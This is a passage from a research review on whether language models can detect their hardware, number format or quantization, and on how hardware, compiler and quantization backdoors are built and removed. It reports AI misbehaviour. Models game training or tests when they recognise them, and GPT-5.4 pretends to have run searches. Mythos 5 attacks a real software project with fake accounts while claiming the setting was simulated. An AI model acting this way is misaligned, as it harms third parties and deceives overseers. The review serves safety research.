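of its length. In the most sensitive model, dropout had no effect on the answers up to a rate of 1.2 percent, which corresponds to a change of about 11 percent. For the other seven models, the highest rate without an effect was between 6 and 36 percent, or a change of 25 to 75 percent. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations in Khatri's experiments by about 1 percent or less. The comparison is rough, because the dropout acted on the output of each component in every layer, while Khatri measured the accumulated result. Still, it gives no reason to think that these models would notice a difference as small as a change of batch size.

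Rounding is also a different kind of disturbance from added noise. It affects every token, so the model has no clean sentence to compare with a disturbed one. It is repeatable, whereas dropout and Gaussian noise are sampled again each time. Fornasiere and colleagues list quantization among the things they want to test next.

Their main worry is that a model able to recognise dropout could use it to detect training without any clue in the prompt, since developers who use dropout apply it during training and switch it off afterwards. If its trainers wanted a different answer from the one it would otherwise give, the model would have a reason to give the wanted answer during training, to avoid an update that would change it. It could then give the other answer later. None of the eight models is known to behave this way. According to the models' technical reports, none was trained with dropout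 or added noise. Many recent models are trained without dropout, although Fornasiere and colleagues cite a 2026 model from Microsoft that used it.

### Introspection, or a sense that something is off?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such reports. If models have a general ability to inspect their own activations, better models might one day notice rounding without special training. If models only react to large irregularities, they would probably not notice a number format that has been the same since the first token.

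The current debate began with *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They did so at the start of their answers, before the injection could have affected any text they could read back.

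Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so a model that says "bf16" only because most models use bf16 would fail. The model must not have inferred it from reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation *of* the state, rather than directly from the state itself. A model pushed towards the word "love" could say that it is thinking about love without meeting this last condition. Lindsey did not test the last condition directly, and stresses that the ability is unreliable and that the models may invent further details.

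Critics first asked whether an injection might just make "yes" more likely. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet the same model could identify, with up to 88 percent accuracy, which of ten sentences they had altered, and a bias towards "yes" cannot explain that. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports no false alarms in larger models across several wordings of the question. It also traces detection in a Gemma model to early internal features that respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce a "no".

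*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general. They argue that success on this test can't establish introspection, but don't claim that models lack it.

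Other results fit that account. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can often detect that something has happened without identifying what, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told their model that they had changed its weights when they had actually changed its activations. It did about as well as when they told it the truth, which suggests that it could not distinguish the two kinds of intervention. That distinction would matter for a model inferring its serving setup, because quantization changes the weights and a new chip changes only the arithmetic.

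In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They count noticing an internal change as introspective if the report depends on that change, doesn't rely on the model's own output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. In three models, they found one small group of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that affects where it locates the change. This makes the reports look less like an accident of wording, but it isn't enough for Singh and colleagues, who want evidence that the model represents its own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could pass many of these tests by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold.

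By that standard, Dai and Fan's modified models have a very good sensor but have not been shown to introspect. The models' reports are accurate and depend on the arithmetic, but the models may be doing little more than reading a gauge. This may not matter much to someone worried about what a model can find out, since reading a gauge would be enough to find out about the arithmetic.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a looser definition of introspection and accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case. Temperature acts on the logits after the model has computed them, so the model can infer it only from text it has already written, which anyone else could also read. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which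 the process must be more reliable than any that an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. Izawa and colleagues cite a finding that models guess their own temperature no better than another model's. Quantization is a better candidate under the stricter definition because it leaves a strong trace in the activations and almost none in the text.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did not find even the basic ability. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and compared their answers with their answers from unaltered runs. The models' reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on the two models with carefully calibrated interventions detected the change 75 and 95.8 percent of the time, and a model trained for the task got all 200 of its test trials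 right. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it gave was lower when its activations had been altered, so the signal had reached the output.

Ferrara's result seems to contradict Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that most of their models could detect a disturbance. Most of their models were larger than Ferrara's, and the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was among the weaker ones at detection. They also strengthened the disturbance until it began to interfere with answering simple questions. Model size and disturbance strength may therefore explain much of the disagreement, though nobody has run both tests on the same models.

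Whether a model could notice rounding differences also depends on how strong they are. In the main experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, or about 400 times the shift that Khatri measured when the batch size changed in bf16. Most of these experiments also added vectors that represent concepts, whereas rounding errors have no such meaning. When Zou and colleagues used random vectors of the same length instead, their models located them less often than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of equal size hardly changed their model's answers. Rubin and colleagues did get correct reports of meaningless disturbances, but they used very strong vectors, and Fornasiere and colleagues got them by adding noise to every layer. The introspection experiments therefore give little reason to expect that an unmodified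 model would notice ordinary rounding differences, whichever side is right about what introspection is.

### Chips and batches remain untested

All the direct evidence concerns number formats or deliberate changes to the activations. None of these studies asked a model to name its GPU or batch size, or trained one to do so.

The comparison of activations in *FloatDoor* is evidence that the type of chip leaves a trace. But a model would have to recognise the chip from a single set of activations on a new prompt, which is much harder than comparing two. In Dai and Fan's experiment, changing the backend also altered their added signal, enough to make the models name the wrong number format. The models had no way to report that the backend had changed, and because the chip and the code changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

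Changing the batch size in bf16 causes shifts about as small as the differences between floating-point formats, which Dai and Fan's probe could barely detect. This suggests that batch size would also be hard to detect, but the two kinds of rounding difference may have different patterns, so only a direct test could settle the question.

A numerical difference can affect what a model does even if the model can't report it. Researchers have already altered models so that their behaviour depends on the hardware, without relying on self-report.

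## Can a model behave differently on different hardware without knowing it?

Yes, a model's behaviour can depend on its serving setup even when nothing in the model represents that setup. For example, when two candidate answers are nearly tied, rounding differences between two chips can lead the model to give a different answer on each.

In an ordinary model, such near-ties occur by chance and mostly change the wording of an answer. Someone who can alter the weights can choose where they occur or amplify the effect of rounding errors. Several research teams have done this to demonstrate the risk. They call the result a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that is built into a model and appears only under a certain condition, the trigger. In these studies, the trigger is wholly or partly a feature of the serving setup.

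### Images whose label depends on the GPU

Schlögl and colleagues altered images until an unmodified classifier labelled them differently on different processors. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can instead change the classifier's weights so that a chosen image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. The rounding difference between two GPUs then puts the image on opposite sides of the boundary.

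The difference between two GPUs' results can be tiny. Möller and colleagues give the example of summing the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

The researchers tested three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five NVIDIA platforms: an H100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, an A100, and a virtualized A100 that several users can share. For each pair of platforms, they made 100 attempts in each of three number formats, each on a new randomly chosen image. They report success rates above 94 percent for all pairs but one, though the spread in their fp32 results for the vision transformer implies that a few pairs were somewhat below that. The rates were still high for every pair. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance.

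The exception was ResNet on the two versions of the A100. They gave identical bits, which puts them in one equivalence class for that model, so there was no rounding difference to exploit.

Möller and colleagues also tried to make one platform mislabel an image that all the others still labelled correctly. This worked at least 90 percent of the time in 11 of 14 combinations of classifier and platform. In the other three, all involving the vision transformer, it worked 64 to 69 percent of the time.

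The attack affects only images that the attacker chose in advance, and it succeeds less often as the attacker adds more of them to one model. More than half of the attempts succeeded with four images, but the attack became ineffective with five. The attacker must also be able to change the weights before the victim uses the model, and must know which GPUs the victim has.

These experiments covered only image classifiers, but Möller and colleagues conclude that the attack should work on any model that shows rounding differences on the target hardware. Their best evidence is that the attack on the vision transformer worked about equally well whether the model's first layer rounded differently or identically on a pair of GPUs, so the source of the differences hardly mattered. Still, three classifiers are a small basis for a claim about all models, especially since a language model makes hundreds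 of choices in a row rather than one choice from a fixed list of labels.

### The same effect in language models

*FloatDoor* extended the idea to two Qwen language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker adds weights that amplify the small differences between platforms inside the model until later layers can respond to them. This allows the behaviour to change on any prompt, without a prepared near-tie.

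In the main test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote code with security flaws in 49.0 percent of test tasks on an A100 and 15.7 percent on an H200, with the same weights and prompts. The rate was already 11.8 percent before the final stage of alteration because the tasks were hard enough to produce some flaws. The A100 rate had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap between the GPUs is clear. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 points.

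A simpler version of the 4-billion-parameter model began each answer with a marker that depended on the platform. The marker was right 92 to 99 percent of the time across five sets of platforms, which included GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's processors. Accuracy was lowest for the closely related H100 and H200. The researchers fixed the batch size at one, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist on a busy server.

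Unlike the image classifiers, these Qwen models contain an internal signal that indicates the platform, much like the models that Dai and Fan trained to report their number format. But the signal only steers the output, and nobody trained these models to describe it or tested whether they could.

### Compilers and quantization as triggers

A compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular chip, for example by merging several operations into one. The merged version is mathematically the same but rounds differently. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied three widely used compilers and two chips, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. In unaltered image classifiers, compiling changed the output scores by about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶.

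They then built classifiers with a backdoor that worked only if the model had been compiled and the image contained a small added pattern. Before compilation, the pattern had no effect, and four standard backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen label 97 to 100 percent of the time. The method also worked on two text classifiers. One version responded 99.8 percent of the time with one compiler on the GPU but only at chance level in five other combinations of compiler and chip, so its trigger depended on both software and hardware.

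Quantization changes the weights themselves, which gives an attacker much more scope to change the model's behavior. Many slightly different full-precision models round to the same quantized model, so a well-behaved model can become harmful when a user quantizes it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. One altered coding model wrote secure code 82.6 percent of the time in full precision and 2.8 percent in 8-bit form. The original model scored 70.5 percent in full precision, so a user comparing those scores would have preferred the altered one.

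Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, a family of file formats popular for running models on personal computers. One altered Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote secure code every time in full precision, but only 11 to 44 percent of the time in nine GGUF formats of 2 to 6 bits. In a separate test on four smaller models with safety training, jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 15 percent of the time in full precision and 75 to 94 percent of the time after 4-bit quantization.

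The table compares the numerical changes behind these results. The quantization figures are averages that the 2025 study measured in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Trigger | Size of the numerical change | What the attacker could control |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | About 0.000001 in a sum equal to 1 (fp32) | The label of a few chosen images |
| Compiler | Less than 0.000001 in the output scores | The label of any image with an added pattern |
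| 8-bit quantization | Weights rounded in steps of about 0.0007 | General behaviour on ordinary prompts |
| 4-bit quantization | Weights rounded in steps of about 0.007 | General behaviour on ordinary prompts |

The rows measure different quantities, so the comparison is only rough. But quantization steps are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the fp32 rounding differences, and they affect most of the model's weights at once. The success rate of a quantization backdoor is therefore weak evidence of what a change of GPU could do. *FloatDoor* complicates the pattern because it produced general behaviour from small rounding differences by amplifying them first.

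### What removes these backdoors

Backdoors that depend on the type of GPU tend to be fragile, because almost any change to the weights also changes the rounding. Möller and colleagues found that a single step of further training on clean images left 6.0 percent of the backdoors working in the vision transformer, 0.3 percent in ResNet and none in EfficientNet. After three steps, fewer than 1 percent still worked in any model. They recommend actively changing the model in this way.

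Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoors. Depending on the classifier and the pair of GPUs, nearly all, about half, about a fifth or almost none of them still worked. Running fp32 models partly in 16-bit arithmetic left 10 to 25 percent working. Random noise in the image had little effect until it reached about a thousand times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, after which the backdoors' success rate fell quickly.

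*FloatDoor* reports that switching the model to fp32, or setting the smallest tenth of its weights to zero, cut the share of prompts with the right platform marker on both GPUs from 100 percent to below 1 percent, while benchmark scores moved by less than a point. The tests used the model that produced markers, so extending the result to insecure code is an inference.

Möller and colleagues built their backdoors in fp32 with high success rates, so fp32 itself does not protect against such attacks. Switching to a format that the builder did not plan for is probably what disables a backdoor. *FloatDoor* notes that an attacker who expected these countermeasures might get around them.

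Further training worked less well against the compiler backdoors. In three classifiers, it reduced the backdoors' success rate from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 percent in clean models. Chen and colleagues conclude that further training is not a sufficient defence.

The simplest countermeasure to a backdoor activated by quantization is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them. In the 2024 study, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code from one model in 8-bit form from 18.5 to 97.5 percent, with almost no loss of ability. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's coding, and a tenth as much left most of the backdoor in place. The 2025 study found that the right amount differs between models, and Egashira and colleagues had no way to predict it.

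Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared several defences on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their own method uses ordinary prompts to find where quantization changes the model's computation most, then restores the full-precision result there. For one Qwen model with three different backdoors, it cut the jailbreak success rate after quantization from 82–88 percent to at most 3.8 percent. Noise did equally well when the amount was well chosen, but a tenth as much left the rate at 33 percent for one of the backdoors. A user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't run this comparison to choose the amount. Against a different type of quantization attack, the existing defences largely failed, while their method still worked. The method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, since it uses that model as the reference.

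### Cases that nobody planned

The clearest case without tampering comes from machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that when the unlearning methods were designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

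The mechanism is the same as in the quantization backdoors. Unlearning methods make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging other abilities. If a change is too small to move a weight to a different quantization step, the quantized weight is the same as it was before unlearning, and the knowledge returns. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why 4-bit formats preserve unlearning so much worse than 8-bit ones. Its simplified calculation gives 128 steps for 8 bits and 8 steps for 4 bits over the same range, so each 4-bit step is 16 times as wide and can round away much larger changes.

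Developers could easily miss this because, according to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), researchers still usually test unlearning in full precision, immediately after training, although most deployed models are quantized. In the paper's tests, the unlearned knowledge came back after 4-bit quantization with every gradient-based method. Newer methods reduce the problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes one whose 4-bit models stay close to the full-precision versions.

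In August and September 2025, faults on particular hardware accidentally made some answers worse in Anthropic's commercial service. InfoQ reports that a configuration error on the company's TPU servers corrupted some answers from Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for four to nine days. A hidden bug in the TPU compiler affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and a third bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. The causes were hard to find because the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident notice, adds that one of the problems also affected Opus 3. The company could fix these mistakes, whereas rounding differences occur even when everything works as designed. But the incident shows that users can get worse answers from a model on one type of chip even if its weights haven't changed.

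Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face without otherwise altering them. In 31, they found image patterns that made the compiled model give a different label from the original at least 80 percent of the time, even when the rest of the image was randomised. However, they had searched for images on which the top two labels were almost tied. On ordinary test images, the clean classifiers in their main experiments gave the same label before and after compilation 99.94 to 100 percent of the time. The 31 models are evidence that such inputs exist for untampered models, but they give almost no indication of how often a user would encounter one.

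No published case appears to show a change of GPU type alone causing a large or harmful change in an untampered model's behaviour.

### What a test on one setup covers

A model that passes a test on one serving setup has not been fully checked on another, though how much this matters depends on what differs between them. Quantization can undo both safety training and unlearning, so a quantized model needs its own safety tests. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues recommended that users run such tests before deployment and that model-sharing sites check how models behave when quantized, which they noted no popular site did at the time. With GGUF files, these tests can easily end up being nobody's responsibility, because the developer who tests the model, the volunteer who quantizes it and the person who runs it are often three different people.

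Changing chips is less of a concern if the weights come from a trusted source. For weights from an unknown source, *FloatDoor* shows that an auditor testing on an H200 could measure a nearly normal rate of insecure code while users with an A100 got three times as much. Repeating the test on an A100 would reveal the difference, because it appears on ordinary prompts.

Repeating the test would not reveal a backdoor like those of Möller and colleagues unless the test happened to include one of the attacker's chosen images. If such an image caused a failure, an investigator who reran it on a different GPU would probably see the correct label. To reproduce the failure, the investigator would need the same type of GPU and number format, and often the same batch size.

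## Could such a signal tell a model that it is being tested?

A model could in principle recognise a test from rounding differences, but no published experiment has shown a model doing so, and the text of a test is usually a much clearer clue. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They worry about it because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in deployment, and those predictions may be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

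Rounding could affect a test in this way only if five conditions all held:

- Tests run on a different serving setup from production, meaning the systems that answer customers.
- The difference reaches the model's activations.
- The model can read it there.
- The model knows which setup means "test".
- The model acts on that belief.

| Condition | Number format | Type of chip | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
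| Tests and production differ | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The difference reaches the activations | Shown | Shown | Shown in 16-bit formats |
| The model can read it | Only after special training | Only in tampered models, which were not asked to report it | Untested |
| It knows which setup means "test" | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| It acts on that belief | Only for textual cues | Only for textual cues | Only for textual cues |

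### Where developers and evaluators run their tests

Companies publish little about the machines they test on. The most informative account is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attempt to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. The researchers cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. After the release, they compared the forecasts with what happened in production.

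Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error came mainly from the test environment rather than the conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the environment had matched production perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated the test replies with a different sampling pipeline from the one used in production. They have since corrected this.

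This is good evidence that a leading company's tests can unintentionally differ from production in ways that can affect results. Williams and colleagues don't say whether the two pipelines used different chips, number formats or batch sizes, so it is weak evidence about rounding.

Other accounts leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the tests "run on dedicated infrastructure", separate from customer data and without the misuse filters and monitoring that the company adds to released models. But "infrastructure" could mean the simulated networks that the model attacks rather than the chips that run the model. The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, describes tests with open internet access and some safety filters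 disabled. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, adds that neither of the two models involved was on sale in the configuration that AISI tested. However, switching off a separate filter need not change the model's own arithmetic.

Anthropic uses three makes of chip in production, so there is no single production setup for a test to differ from. After the faults of August and September 2025, the company conceded that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", as Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. It said this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. An unofficial summary of the same statement, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, lists a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems". This suggests that at least some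 evaluations had been running elsewhere, although quality checks are not safety tests.

Some safety tests may therefore run on a numerically different setup, but no company or evaluator appears to have published enough detail to confirm this.

### How would a model know what the setup means?

Even if tests do run on a different setup, a model would still have to detect the difference, and unmodified models could not reliably name even their number format. Dai and Fan point out a further problem with their own modified models, which can report that they are running at 4-bit precision, for example, but cannot report how this affects their ability. They were trained only to recognise their state, which is a separate skill from understanding what it implies.

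It is hard to see how a model would learn that a particular setup indicates a test. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so the model can't learn from its own deployment which hardware and software production uses. It has more exposure to the hardware used in training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs of one type, the GB300. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards good attempts.) If Beam learned to recognise that GPU's rounding, it would at most associate the rounding with training. The rounding still wouldn't reliably identify a test, because tests might run on other GPUs and users can also run Beam, an open model, on GB300s.

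Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about this route. They call the ability to recognise training "training awareness" and note that researchers have so far tested it only by asking models to classify text. They quote a 2026 document in which Anthropic says its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In machine learning, a distribution usually means the mix of inputs a model receives, so this is probably a finding about prompts and tasks. Still, it suggests that if training also left a readable numerical trace, that trace might be useful to a model.

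Models can also misread technical clues that are much plainer than rounding. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The model set out to publish a malicious software package. It noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations that had certified its secure connections, and it took the system date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged, although the certificates and the date were both genuine.

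A likely explanation is that the model's training data ended before those certificates and that date had become familiar. New chips and software versions would cause the same problem. An unfamiliar pattern of rounding might mean that the model is being tested or that the provider has bought new GPUs.

### How much would the chip give away?

A model that recognised its chip perfectly, and knew exactly where its developer used each type, might still learn very little. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of all requests are tests, and that one type of GPU serves 90 percent of tests and 50 percent of production requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are tests, and 90 of those run on this GPU. The other 9,900 come from customers, and 4,950 of those run on it too. The probability that a request on this GPU is a test is therefore

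90 / (90 + 4,950) ≈ 1.8 percent.

Recognising the GPU raises the probability from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the GPU's share of production, again with invented numbers.

| Share of tests on this GPU | Share of production on this GPU | Probability that a request on it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% |
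| 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |

If tests and production use the GPU equally, the model learns nothing. If production never uses it, the model can be certain. In between, what counts is the ratio of the two shares. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of a test after the clue = odds before × (share of tests / share of production).

Here the odds of a test before seeing the signal are 1 to 99, and the ratio is 90/50, or 1.8. For a test to be as likely as not, the ratio would have to be 99, so the GPU would have to serve only about 0.9 percent of production.

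The clue is weaker if the model sometimes misidentifies the GPU. If there are two types of GPU and the model identifies each correctly 80 percent of the time, the 1.8 percent falls to about 1.5 percent. Once the model is sure of the GPU, it learns little more from seeing the same one throughout a longer conversation, though the additional text can keep supplying new clues.

The bottom rows of the table describe a test setup that customers rarely or never get. An evaluator could create one while trying to make results reproducible. Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for reproducible greedy runs, but if the model serves customers in bf16, an evaluator who follows this advice runs the tests in a different number format. Fortunately, Dai and Fan's probe could barely detect this difference.

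### What models infer from the text

Textual clues are much stronger. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether each came from production or from a test. The tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and checks for deceptive behaviour. The model correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each type of test, and mistook 5.38 percent of the production conversations for tests. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

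In the invented example, these rates give a ratio of about 18, compared with 1.8 for the GPU. Reading the text would raise the probability of a test from 1 percent to about 16 percent.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *EvalDetectBench*, using 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about every record, and scored the record by how many answers pointed to a test. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model had the highest AUROC of that company's models.

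Li and colleagues asked the model directly, so they treat such scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that the style of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores. For instance, all the judges rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. So some of what looks like evaluation awareness is recognition of a writing style.

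Much of the rest may come from recognizing a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell tests from real use in ordinary chat transcripts. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of prompts in which some test questions looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. One Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, little better than guessing.

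In all three studies, a model read a written record of an earlier run. The record doesn't preserve that run's rounding, so the scores measure only textual clues. A numerical clue would appear only in the model taking the test.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside the models as they processed the prompts. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the probe separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The two sets also differ in style, so it's unclear how much the models were reacting to format. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Whether an answer mentioned a test was almost unrelated to the probe's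 score for that prompt.

As with number format, an evaluator who finds no mention of hardware in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the hardware had no influence.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Telling a model that it is being tested sometimes changes its behavior, but the effect varies in size and direction. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical had little effect on average, although it raised one small Qwen model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The drop when models were told that the situation was real suggests that they don't simply behave better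 when they think they are being watched.

The evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which such reasoning had a limited effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1 percent when they had reason to. The studies used different models and tests, so their findings could all be right.

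Developers now report the problem in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Li and colleagues cite the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model remarked so often on being tested. AISI also advised caution in interpreting its tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing.

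The clearest recent case comes from AISI's tests of Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

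Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the scenario in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test may thus have been partly an excuse. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

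AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. These two expert teams disagree even though they had long written reasoning to examine. They would have had much less evidence if the clue to the test had been a pattern in the last digits of the activations.

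### An emerging risk, or a redundant clue?

Izawa and colleagues argue that a model that recognises its computational state could adjust its behaviour to that state and so make benchmark results unreliable. Their example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. They are reassured that models lack this awareness by default, but call it "an emerging risk" because training can partly produce it. Fornasiere and colleagues worry about clues in the model's activations, which an evaluator could not remove by rewriting every question to look natural.

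The strongest reason to doubt that the numerical signal matters today is that the text of a test already provides strong clues. A model that can identify nearly every standard test from its format doesn't need to identify its GPU. Any language model can also use the textual clues without special training, whereas using the numerical signal depends on several conditions that nobody has shown to hold.

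A second clue is not always redundant, because the likelihood ratios of independent clues multiply. In the invented example, the text alone gives a probability of 16 percent, and adding the GPU raises it to 25 percent. The second clue is redundant only where the first has already settled the question, as it often has for the most dangerous tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the environment, and suggests that the first kind may be unavoidable. Some risks arise only in high-stakes situations where nobody yet deploys models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the environment. The serving setup is part of the environment, and it could matter most in tests that resemble everyday use.

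### What if tests become realistic?

Tests of that kind now exist. Williams and colleagues reused real conversations in simulated deployments and removed most signs of a test. They measured how often, in production and in simulation, GPT-5.2 labelled a record as a test, the model remarked during its work that someone was testing its alignment, and the model reasoned about the process overseeing it. Each rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. In the older alignment tests, remarks about being tested were at least 67 times as common as in production.

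They also made progress on programming tasks, where a realistic test needs believable responses from files and network services. A second model imitated those responses, and a third tried to pick the real record from a pair. When the second model had little information, the third mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent when the second model had the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50 percent would mean that the third model could not tell the two apart.

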